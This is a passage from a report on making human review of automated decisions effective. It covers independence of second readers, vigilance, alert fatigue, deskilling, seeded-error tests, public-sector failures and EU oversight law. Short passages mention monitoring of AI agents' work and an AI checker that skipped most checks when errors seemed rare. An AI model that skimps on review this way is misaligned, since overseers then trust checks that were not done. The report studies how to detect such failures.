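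The traffic light changed how physicians saw the advice and also gave them new evidence, in effect a second opinion from three other models. The planted errors may be unusually easy for those models to detect because ChatGPT did not make them itself. If several models make the same error without it being planted, the light could turn green on a wrong answer and make it more convincing. A hospital should therefore test such a signal on real errors from its own system.

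Half of the recommendations in the trial were wrong, far more than most organisations would tolerate. Suppose a red light appears for 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. When half the answers are wrong, 80% of red lights mark wrong answers. When 5% are wrong, only 17% do, and reviewers may learn to ignore them. Reading the signal takes seconds, so most of the time it adds is spent on the checks it prompts, including checks of answers that turn out to be right.

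### When a second reading is independent enough

The remaining option is to have somebody or something else read the case. This helps only to the extent that the two readers miss different things. Suppose each misses a share m of the true cases, and let φ be the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both readers always miss the same cases. If a flag from either reader is enough to trigger a closer look, the share of true cases that the second reader adds is

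m × (1 − m) × (1 − φ)

If each reader misses 20% of the true cases and their misses are unrelated, the second reader finds another 16% of the true cases, leaving 4% undetected. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, the second reader adds only 8%, and if it is 1, the second reader adds nothing.

Whether that is enough depends on the base rate and the costs. A second reading pays for itself when

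base rate × m × (1 − m) × (1 − φ) × L > c

where L is the loss from a missed case and c is the average cost of the second reading, including the work of settling disagreements and following up extra false alarms. If 1% of cases are true, a miss costs $20,000 and c is $10, the second reading is worthwhile as long as φ is below about 0.69. If c rises to $20, φ has to be below about 0.38. So no single level of independence is "enough", but an organisation can calculate its own.

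It can estimate φ from true cases that both readers have judged separately. If each missed 40 out of 200 and they both missed the same 20, then

φ = (0.10 − 0.20²) ÷ (0.20 × 0.80) = 0.375

The second reader would have caught half of the first reader's misses. The sample should include cases found by some means other than the two readings, such as interval cancers in breast screening. A sample limited to cases that at least one reader found leaves out those that both missed, which makes the second reading look far better than it is.

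Choosing the right readers for each case may also help. *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (Paat and Shen, 2025) uses conformal sets to decide whose answers to combine for each image. In a simulation based on real people's image labels, this worked better than simpler ways of choosing.

Software, like people, can lose its independence when it sees the first reader's answer. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians who judged first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The AI had instructions to analyse the case independently, but in 48% of a sample of these cases its own list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses. When the AI went first, the figure was 3%. Each sample had only 29 cases, but the difference is large. When the AI has seen the clinician's answer, its agreement may be repetition rather than independent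 confirmation. A designer can prevent this by sending the model only the case file, storing its answer, and bringing in the clinician's answer when the system compares the two.

### Matching the design to the error

Where no experiment measured the time, the table gives a rough planning estimate.

| Design | Error it addresses | Extra time | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person judges first | Anchoring on a wrong answer | 1 to 1.5 minutes on a ten-minute case | Mixed: forcing designs as a group helped the public with meals, but judging first did not help physicians with heart sounds |
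| Machine's answer first | Overlooking a possibility | None | One trial with an accurate AI and no planted errors, so no test of safety |
| Explanation that people can check | Accepting a wrong answer because checking is too much work | Seconds, if it points to the evidence | Good for large mazes, where every wrong answer had a visible flaw; little from professional work |
| Explanation that only gives reasons | None reliably | Time to read it | Three tasks with no significant gain over confidence alone |
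| Conformal set | Fixing on one answer when several are plausible | No consistent change | Two experiments with non-specialists; helpful when sets are small |
| Warning about a particular answer | Accepting wrong advice without checking | Seconds, plus the checks it prompts | One randomised trial with 72 physicians and planted errors |
| Independent second reading | Misses that the two readers do not share | A full reading if a person does it, plus time to settle disagreements | Follows from arithmetic if the overlap is low, which each organisation has to measure |

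## Staff the review and preserve skill

Most experiments on review designs last an hour or two, but reviewers do the job for years. They may become less attentive during a shift, learn to ignore alerts after frequent false alarms, or become unable to do the work alone after long reliance on a machine. Some of these effects are much smaller in real work than in the laboratory, and each needs a different remedy.

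### Attention during a shift

In 1943, the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why radar operators were missing German submarines. As *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) recounts, Mackworth had people watch a clock hand that moved in regular steps and report the rare jumps of two steps at once. They missed about 15% of these double jumps in the first half-hour of a two-hour watch and about a quarter in each later half-hour, according to the results he published in 1948. Psychologists call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement, and it is the reason for the half-hour limit that Bainbridge cited. *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) describes it as one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, although researchers still dispute its cause.

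Radiologists reading mammograms show little decline in cancer detection over long sessions. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) analysed the work of 360 readers who examined mammograms from more than a million women in England. The readers set their own pace and took breaks when they liked. Across 200 consecutive examinations, which took most of them more than two hours, the share of cancers they found did not fall significantly. The share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%, mostly because they recalled fewer healthy women, and their average time per examination fell from 74 seconds to 55.

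These results don't rule out a modest decline. The odds ratio for finding a cancer was 0.998 for every five extra examinations, which compounds to a fall of about 4% over 100 examinations and 8% over 200. For 200 examinations, the 95% confidence interval is from a 21% fall to a 3% rise. An earlier Norwegian study of 610,104 women found a statistically significant fall of 5% over the first 100 examinations, along with 19% fewer false alarms. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that readers in both countries began to require stronger evidence before recalling a woman, rather than becoming worse at seeing cancers.

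Pace seems to matter more than session length. European rules limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of X-ray images at a time. In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (2023), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues let 22 screeners at an international airport continue for up to 60 minutes. Their detection rate held steady when bags arrived at a low or average rate. When bags arrived quickly, the screeners sped up and missed more as the session went on. Buser and colleagues describe an earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez that found the same pattern. Above 5.4 images a minute, detection fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30.

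The screeners in the 2023 study could stop when they felt tired, and their sessions averaged only 35 minutes, so the results do not show that everyone can work for an hour. But the results are consistent with a difference between the tasks. Mackworth's double jump lasted only a moment, while a mammogram stays on the screen until the reader has finished. A strict time limit therefore makes more sense for someone watching a live feed than for someone working through stored cases.

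### Why people miss rare targets

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to search cluttered images for tools. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Part of the explanation is that people demand more evidence for something they rarely see. This can be rational. To minimise the total cost of errors, a reviewer should flag a case when

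likelihood ratio of the evidence > [(1 − p) ÷ p] × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

where p is the base rate. If both errors cost the same, the threshold is 1 when half of the cases are positive and 99 when 1% are. But if a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold at 1% drops to about 0.1, and the reviewer should flag even cases where the evidence points weakly the other way. The danger is that reviewers adjust to how rare the target is without giving enough weight to the cost of missing it. People also give up searching sooner when they seldom find anything.

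Professionals can also miss more targets when targets are rare. In 2013, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the routine work of a screening clinic. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers, but only 12% when they read the same 100 images as a separate set. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020), in *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, also found that professional baggage screeners changed their threshold with the frequency of targets. David Gur and colleagues found no significant effect in 2003 when they varied the share of abnormal chest images from 2% to 28%, but they measured accuracy by AUC, which does not change when readers only move their threshold.

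A filter can reduce this problem for the cases it flags. In the report's first example, the filter raised the share of true cases from 0.1% to 4.5%. But a filter could worsen the problem for unflagged cases if people still review them, because reviewers soon learn that these are almost never true cases.

### Too many false alarms

Only 4.5% of the filter's alerts are true. In a 1995 experiment by James Bliss and colleagues, most people responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. If reviewers likewise acted on 4.5% of alerts and could not tell true ones from false, they would act on only about 43 of the 950 real cases.

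Real reviewers can often tell the difference, so a high override rate does not prove that they have stopped paying attention. In 2014, Karen Nanji and colleagues reported on 157,483 alerts that appeared when doctors at an American medical centre prescribed drugs to outpatients. The doctors overrode 53% of them. The researchers then checked a sample of the overrides against patients' records:

| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides that were appropriate |
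|---|---|---|
| Patient has an allergy | 77% | 92% |
| Drug or dose unsuitable for weak kidneys | 78% | 12% |

Doctors overrode the two kinds of alert at almost the same rate, but most of the allergy alerts were a nuisance and most of the kidney alerts deserved attention. A hospital should suppress many of the allergy alerts and find out why doctors ignore the kidney alerts.

The number of alerts may matter more than how long people have been receiving them. In a 2017 study of primary care clinicians, Jessica Ancker and colleagues found that the likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder in the same visit. Clinicians were also less likely to accept reminders when more of them were repeats. But their response to newly introduced alerts did not decline over time, which is evidence against gradual desensitization. If the number of alerts does matter more, removing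 repeated and low-value alerts should help more than rotating the staff who receive them.

### Skill that people lose

The best-known evidence that AI erodes professional skill comes from four Polish clinics that introduced AI software in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports how often 19 experienced doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, when they worked without the software. They found at least one in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795) in the three months before the software was introduced, and in 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for this 6-percentage-point fall is 1.6 to 10.5 points.

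The date of the examination determined whether the software was on, so doctors could not assign easier patients to one condition. But the main comparison is between two periods that also differed in other ways. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the freed capacity to take patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The clinics with the highest detection rates at the start also saw the largest falls, which can happen when luck has inflated the first figure. Sánchez adds seasonal variation as a possible cause. Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the fall, but it cannot correct for unrecorded differences.

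Even with the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than before it was introduced. This could mean that their technique had declined in general, or that the later patients had fewer adenomas. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed.

Two other studies found no loss. In Norway, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after the use of similar software. They counted patients in whom a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

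| Doctors | Before | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment, neither group's rate after the removal differed significantly from its rate before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. The study also has weaknesses as a test of lost skill. The software did not help the experienced doctors, so they had little reason to depend on it. The less experienced ones gained an average of 17 months' practice between the first phase and the last, which could hide a loss.

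The second study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), covers three years at a Japanese centre that installed AI in half of its examination rooms. As in Poland, AI remained in use, but detection without it did not decline. Like the Polish study, this one was not randomised, and doctors may have improved for other reasons over the three years. The Polish result is a reason to monitor unaided performance, but it does not prove that skill fades within three months. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would work for periods with and without AI, in random order.

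### Skill that people never acquire

Researchers in medical education call it never-skilling when trainees rely on AI from the beginning and never learn to do the work themselves, according to *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026). An expert who has lost a skill can usually relearn it faster than a beginner can learn it. An organisation can also detect the expert's loss by comparing old and new results, but someone who never had the skill has no earlier results to compare. An organisation can lose a skill even if no individual gets worse. If 8% of reviewers leave each year and their replacements learn only with the machine, after ten years only 43% of the staff will have worked without it.

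*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 52 mostly junior software engineers who knew the programming language Python but not Trio, a library for running several tasks at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write two features with Trio, and half of them could use an AI assistant that would produce the correct code if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic's summary, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67% (p = 0.01), with the largest gap on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group finished the coding task about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

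Participants took the quiz right after the task, so the result doesn't show whether the gap would last. How people used the assistant may also matter. Seven participants asked it only about concepts and averaged 65% on the quiz, while four who let it write everything averaged 39%. But participants chose how to use it, and those who asked about concepts may have been more eager to learn.

Other trials have had mixed results. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who had access to AI while learning later did better on a test without it. One learning session raised the other students' scores by about one standard deviation, and AI access added roughly a quarter of that gain. A smaller advantage remained after a week. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), which compares several trials, reports that people who asked for explanations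 or hints tended to learn more than those who asked for finished answers. This pattern, too, depends on what participants chose to do. A sensible precaution is to have trainees attempt each case before the machine gives an answer, and then let it explain.

### What a manager can change

| Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Shorter sessions when cases arrive fast | Tested at airports, where detection fell over time only under a high load |
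| Breaks that reviewers choose themselves | Tested with novices in simulated baggage screening, who did as well as with fixed breaks |
| Rotation between tasks | Plausible; common at airports, but the studies above did not separate its effect from that of rest |
| Regular work without the machine | Plausible as a way to preserve skill, but the colonoscopy studies did not test it against constant use of AI |
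| Training on machine errors | Tested with Manzey's engineering students, who were less likely to accept a wrong diagnosis if they had seen one failure |
| False targets among real cases | Tested in the laboratory; widespread at airports |

Breaks can reduce distress even when they don't improve accuracy. In a simulation Buser and colleagues published in 2020, professional screeners detected as much in 60 minutes without a break as with breaks, but they reported more distress. Breaks and practice both take time away from cases, however, so queues will grow much longer if a team is already close to capacity.

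Working without the machine part of the time may not be enough to preserve skill. After the software arrived, the Polish doctors still did 47% of their examinations without it. If they really lost skill in three months, alternating did not prevent it. What people practise may matter more. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still fly well by hand, even though many said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. For a bank analyst, the equivalent would be practising how to judge from the raw transactions whether an account is suspicious, rather than how to fill in the report.

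Airports insert false targets with threat image projection, software that adds a stored picture of a weapon or another banned item to the X-ray image of a real bag, then immediately identifies it as a test. In the 2023 field study, about one image in 46 contained such an item. This makes targets much more common than real threats alone, but 2% is still in the range where Wolfe's volunteers missed many of them. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people keep a suitable threshold when targets became rare again. A short warm-up before each shift might therefore work as well as test items spread through the day. The false items must look realistic, or reviewers will learn to spot the fakes instead of the threats. A hospital or bank that copies the method must also remove every false case before it leads anyone to treat a patient or freeze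 an account.

### When to let a skill fade

Bainbridge's argument implies that operators need regular practice, because they take over when the situation is hardest. The opposing view is that many skills lose their value once a machine is reliable, the way long division did for most people after the calculator. Anthropic has found the same disagreement among its engineers. Some fear losing the deeper knowledge they need to criticise code, while others care more about the result than about writing the code themselves.

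The dispute becomes easier to settle for a particular job if the costs are explicit. Keeping a skill in practice pays when

N × L × (u × a + w × d) > K

where N is the number of cases a year and L is the cost of a wrong decision. The machine is unavailable for a share u of cases, and practice raises the share of these that people get right by a. The machine is working but wrong in a share w, and practice raises the share of these errors that reviewers catch by d. K is the yearly cost of the practice.

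An organization might handle 100,000 cases a year and lose $400 per error. If its machine is unavailable for 0.5% of cases and wrong in 3%, and practice improves people's performance by 10 percentage points in both situations, the practice prevents 50 errors a year during breakdowns and 300 when the machine is wrong. This saves $140,000. If ten reviewers practise for two hours a week, 48 weeks a year, at $60 an hour, the practice costs $57,600, which is less than it saves. If the machine's error rate falls to 0.5%, the saving drops to $40,000, and the practice costs more than it saves.

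The first term also depends on whether anyone else could do the work. If cases can wait until the machine is running again, or another team can take them, the organisation loses little if its own staff forget how to do the work. But a neighbouring hospital that uses the same software may lose it at the same time, and its staff may be out of practice too. Waiting or using another team doesn't help with the second term, because only the person who sees a wrong answer can reject it. That person may need a narrower skill than doing the whole job, such as recognising the errors this machine tends to make.

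The formula leaves out the value of keeping people who can still judge the machine's output. Members of expert panels that supply reference answers need to be able to read the evidence without help, and so do the people who train newcomers. An organisation that cannot justify practice for all ten reviewers might keep two in practice, at a fifth of the cost. Those two could handle urgent cases during a breakdown and serve on expert panels, but they would not catch the errors that the other eight miss.

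## Test the human check and assign responsibility

An organisation can design and staff a review well and still not know whether it catches errors. Approval logs don't show this, because if the machine is usually right, a careful reviewer and one who approves everything unread leave nearly the same record. Reviewers' own impressions are unreliable too. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a fault. The most direct test is to mix seeded cases, which have known answers, into the real work and count how many of the planted errors reviewers catch.

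### How to run the test

1. Collect errors the machine has really made, from appeals, complaints and audits, and build new cases from them with different names, dates and amounts.
2. Before the test starts, write down which result will trigger a change, what the change will be and who has to make it.
3. Insert the cases at the point where real errors enter. Tell reviewers that tests happen, but not when.
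4. For every case, record the reviewer's first answer, the evidence they opened, the time they spent and whether they overrode the machine.
5. Withdraw each seeded case before it affects anyone, and show the reviewer what they missed.
6. Have a second qualified person re-examine a random sample of finished real cases without seeing the machine's output or the first reviewer's decision. A third person settles disagreements.
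7. Repeat the test every few months. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, recommends checking whether people still notice failures after long exposure to a system, because reliance can grow over time.

The entry point in step 3 matters most when software filters the cases first. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring the share of planted flaws that both automated monitors and people miss. It reports that Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 records of its AI agents' work each week and that people read about 50 of them. If a test gave planted errors directly to those readers, they could score very well even though nearly all real errors went unread.

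Seeded cases should also be rare, since people search differently when targets are common. Adding 60 of them to 30,000 cases would raise the error rate reviewers see from 2% to 2.2%, but adding them to 3,000 cases would raise it to almost 4%. Software that reviews cases may react similarly. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model checking drafts for wrong figures checked more when told that errors were more common. At an error rate of 2%, it checked nothing three times out of four.

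For the records in step 4, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests comparing the median review time with the time available, and the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. An operator who never overrides a machine known to make mistakes is not reviewing its output. An override rate that matches the error rate is much weaker evidence that the review works, because the operator may be overriding the machine in the wrong cases.

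### What 45 out of 60 means

Suppose reviewers catch 45 of 60 seeded errors, or 75%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from 63% to 84%. The number of machine errors that get past the reviewers is

errors left = decisions × machine's error rate × (1 − share caught)

If the machine makes 100,000 decisions and errs in 2% of them, it makes 2,000 errors. Reviewers who catch 75% of those errors miss about 500, or roughly 320 to 740 given the interval around the catch rate.

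That range is calculated as if the 2% error rate were exact. If the rate came from an audit that found 20 errors in 1,000 decisions, allowing for its uncertainty too widens the range to roughly 270 to 930. The formula also omits correct decisions that reviewers wrongly change. If they change 0.5% of the machine's 98,000 correct decisions, they add 490 errors, almost as many as they let through.

Suppose the organisation sets the trigger in step 2 so that it acts if reviewers catch 41 or fewer of the 60 errors. A team that catches 80% of errors would score that low in only about 2% of tests, while a team that catches 60% would do so in about 93%. A team that catches 70% could land on either side of the threshold. In the example, reviewers caught 45, which is above the threshold, so the organisation changes nothing. If it chose the threshold after seeing the result, it could easily persuade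 itself that any score was acceptable.

Results for individual reviewers are much less informative. If 12 people share the 60 seeded cases, each gets five. Even if each reviewer catches 75% of errors on average, there is a 73% chance that at least one will miss three or more. A manager who disciplined that person would probably be punishing them for bad luck.

### When the seeded errors are too easy

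The interval of 63% to 84% covers chance, but not the possibility that the seeded errors differ from real ones. Suppose 40 of the 60 were blatant and 20 were subtle, while only a fifth of the machine's real errors are blatant:

| | Seeded | Caught | Share of real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | 40 | 38 (95%) | 20% |
| Subtle | 20 | 7 (35%) | 80% |

The test score is still 75%, but the catch rate for real errors is only 47% (0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 35%). About 1,060 errors would remain, far outside the estimated range. Adding more seeded cases of the same kind would narrow that range without correcting it.

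Studies of AI reviewers show that the choice of planted errors can affect a test's results. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in astrophysics and machine learning papers, and almost every system detected more of them as they became more blatant. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. For all seven that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. People may find different errors hard to catch, but a test with only inserted mistakes cannot show whether reviewers notice missing information.

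Seeded cases built from past errors may still be too easy, because an organisation knows mainly about the errors that somebody noticed. The blind re-examination in step 6 provides an independent check. If 500 errors remain in 100,000 decisions and reviewers change no right answers to wrong ones, a random sample of 2,000 should contain about ten errors. If 1,060 remain, it should contain about 21. Finding 21 when the seeded test predicted ten would be strong evidence that the seeded errors were too easy, since chance alone would produce 21 or more less than once in 500 samples.

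But the blind sample cannot replace the seeded cases, because at a 2% error rate someone would have to re-examine 3,000 decisions to find 60 machine errors.

### Three checks that failed

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, compared the income that welfare recipients had reported each fortnight with annual totals from the tax office. When the two differed and the recipient did not supply other evidence, the scheme spread the annual total evenly over 26 fortnights and calculated a debt. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and claimed benefits for the other six would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those without work. The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. In 2023, a royal commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

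Staff had previously investigated discrepancies themselves, often by asking employers. From 2016, the scheme left most of that work to the recipients. A government lawyer had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law. In 2017, a tribunal member, Terry Carney, rejected averaging in several cases. The department did not appeal, so the rulings never bound it in other cases, and it continued to use averaging.

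The Dutch tax authority used software to score childcare benefit claims and sent those with the highest scores to officials. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* found that the software treated lack of Dutch citizenship as a risk factor. Parents who had made small mistakes, such as missing part of their own contribution, had to repay the whole benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The software was only part of the cause, because much of the harm came from fraud investigations led by people and from a harsh reading of the law.

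Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Facial recognition software had matched a still from the shop's security video to the photograph on his old driving licence. Detectives had then shown a photo line-up that included him to a security contractor, who picked him out. The contractor had not seen the theft, only the same video. Police held Williams for about 30 hours, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

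| | What the people checking could see | Time they had | Could they refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Recipients saw an income discrepancy and had to find old payslips to explain it | 21 days at first | Recipients could dispute a debt. Staff who objected could not stop the method |
| Dutch benefits | Officials saw the claim, but not the reasons for its high score | Not well documented | They could clear a claim, but had little freedom to reduce the penalty for a small mistake |
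| Detroit arrest | Detectives saw the match and a printed warning that it was only a lead | About ten months between the match and the arrest | Yes, and they could have looked for independent evidence |

A seeded test would have quickly exposed the fault in Robodebt. A few dozen people with irregular work and known fortnightly earnings would have been enough to show that averaging produced false debts. A seeded test could also have shown that Detroit's line-up was a poor check. Face-matching software selects people who look like the person in the video, so a witness who has seen that person only in the video may well choose an innocent lookalike. The line-up therefore added little evidence beyond the software's match.

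Seeded cases would have helped less in the Netherlands, because the rule itself was unjust. An official who correctly spotted a missing payment and demanded the whole benefit back, as the rule required, would have passed the test. Someone has to review the rule separately. In 2017, Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the Dutch tax authority, advised that the authority had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them, but her superiors did not follow the advice.

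### What the law requires

The main European rule on human checks is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit and policing. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the consolidated text, requires that people be able to oversee these systems effectively while they are in use. Suppliers must enable overseers to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of what the article calls "automation bias".

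Knowing that a computer can be wrong does little to stop people from following its mistakes. Skitka's students knew that their computer aid could fail, yet they followed most of its wrong instructions. Article 14 does not set a catch rate or require anyone to measure one. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that traditional compliance tests cannot easily address this kind of requirement. An auditor can see whether software has a stop button, but needs an experiment to establish whether people will press it at the right moment.

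The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisations must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, which should be long enough for a blind re-examination.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in security video. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This requirement does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Article 26 also bars police from relying solely on a match from recorded material to make a decision that harms someone's legal position.

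These rules probably would not have prevented an arrest like the one in Detroit. The police could have been exempt from the two-person rule, and even if they were not, two officers comparing the same blurred still with the same photograph might well have made the same mistake. The police could also have argued that, because they held a line-up, they had not relied solely on the match. Detroit's own rule is more precise. Under a 2024 settlement with Williams, its police need independent evidence before they arrest someone identified by a facial recognition match or by a line-up that directly follows one.

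These duties do not apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that a July 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. FEDIL's *AI Act update* lists a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for certain systems used by public authorities.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. It allows exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

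The EU's Court of Justice has made it harder for an organisation to avoid Article 22 by having someone sign each decision. In *Case C‑634/21* (2023), a lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA would not tell her how it weighted the factors in her score, and argued that its customers made the actual decisions. If that argument had succeeded, she might have been unable to get an explanation, because SCHUFA would have had no duty to give one and the lender did not know how the score worked.

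The court rejected the argument. According to the National Law Review, calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to grant, refuse or end a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court as saying that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The test therefore depends on how much the score influences the outcome, and an organisation's override log may be evidence of that influence. If staff follow the machine in 99.9% of cases and spend ten seconds on each, their signatures are unlikely to be strong evidence that a person made the decision.

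In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR, including Article 22. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights group EDRi, reports that an early compromise draft among the member states left out the proposal to weaken that article. The member states agreed on their position in October 2026, but The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* notes that they still had to negotiate with the European Parliament, so the current rules remain in force.

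American weapons policy leaves more to commanders' judgement. The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot. The US government has explained that the right level can differ between weapons and situations, and that the judgement may consist of deciding when, where and why to use a weapon.

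The directive requires realistic testing, training for operators and controls they can readily understand. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though some supervised weapons that defend bases or ships against sudden or massive attacks are exempt. Because the directive concerns weapons, it largely excludes software such as Maven, which recommends targets to people. It therefore gives little protection to an officer who has too little time to examine a recommendation.

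### Do oversight rules protect anyone?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveys 41 policies and argues that rules like these can make matters worse. The evidence suggests that people cannot do what the policies expect of them. Green argues that the ineffective human check then makes a faulty algorithm look safe, so governments adopt systems that they would otherwise have to justify or abandon.

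Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency, which would first have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all and that experiments support the type of oversight it proposes. The public could then review and reject the plan. Green calls this institutional oversight because it checks the institution's choice to use the system instead of relying on an employee to catch the system's errors one by one.

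Several of the experiments described earlier support his first claim, but it is too general. People and machines together did better than either alone in studies where people were already better than the machine. Green also acknowledges evidence against the claim from child welfare in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In 2020, Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found that a technical fault there had given some families wrong risk scores. The staff who screened calls were less likely to follow the software when its score was wrong. They also had other information, including what the caller had told them, and the authority to disagree.

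*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defends oversight as a layer of safety that an organisation has to build deliberately. Overseers must receive the right information, notice it, interpret it correctly and have a practical way to intervene. Oversight can also happen at several levels. A radiologist might correct one report, a specialist might look for patterns across thousands, and a compliance officer might suspend the system. Looking across many cases answers part of Green's objection, because it can reveal a fault that is invisible in any single case.

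*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) compares two European rules. Article 22 of the GDPR appears to require a human in the loop, but an inattentive clerk could fill that role. Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective oversight, so a well-equipped human on the loop, who monitors the system and can intervene, may protect people better than a clerk who signs every decision.

Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, which is close to Green's second claim. The two sides differ mainly on what should happen when nobody knows whether a check works. Green would keep the system out of use until an agency has evidence that it does. Article 14 requires effective oversight, but does not make a measured catch rate a condition of using the system. Green's default is safer for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as taking away a family's income, and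 a seeded test on past cases can often supply the evidence before launch. His public reviews could also become a formality, but reviewers would at least have weeks to examine a system, while an overseer may have only seconds for each decision.

Green's second claim, that oversight rules make governments adopt more bad systems, is harder to test because testing it requires knowing what governments would have done without the rules. They might have used the same software with no human check.

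### Who takes the blame

A failed check can harm the reviewer as well as the public. In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the person nearest an automated system can similarly absorb the blame when it fails, protecting the reputation of the technology and its makers, even if that person had little control over what happened. Her examples include the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447.

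A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018. Federal investigators found that the car's software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had been looking at her phone, so she bore some blame. But people are poor at watching for rare events, and Uber had reduced its test crews from two people to one, removing the colleague who might have noticed that she was distracted.

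After the Detroit arrest, the police chief blamed sloppy detective work. The detectives had ignored a printed warning, but that does not explain why the department accepted a line-up based on a match as confirmation of that match.

A signature has the same limitation as evidence. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) points out that it identifies who was accountable, but not who shaped the decision. If software ranked the options and wrote the summary, the record should include that too. An organisation can then match responsibility to what each person controlled:

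| What went wrong | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|
| The reviewer had the time, evidence and authority, but did not look | The reviewer |
| The reviewer had 40 seconds for a ten-minute case | The manager who set the workload |
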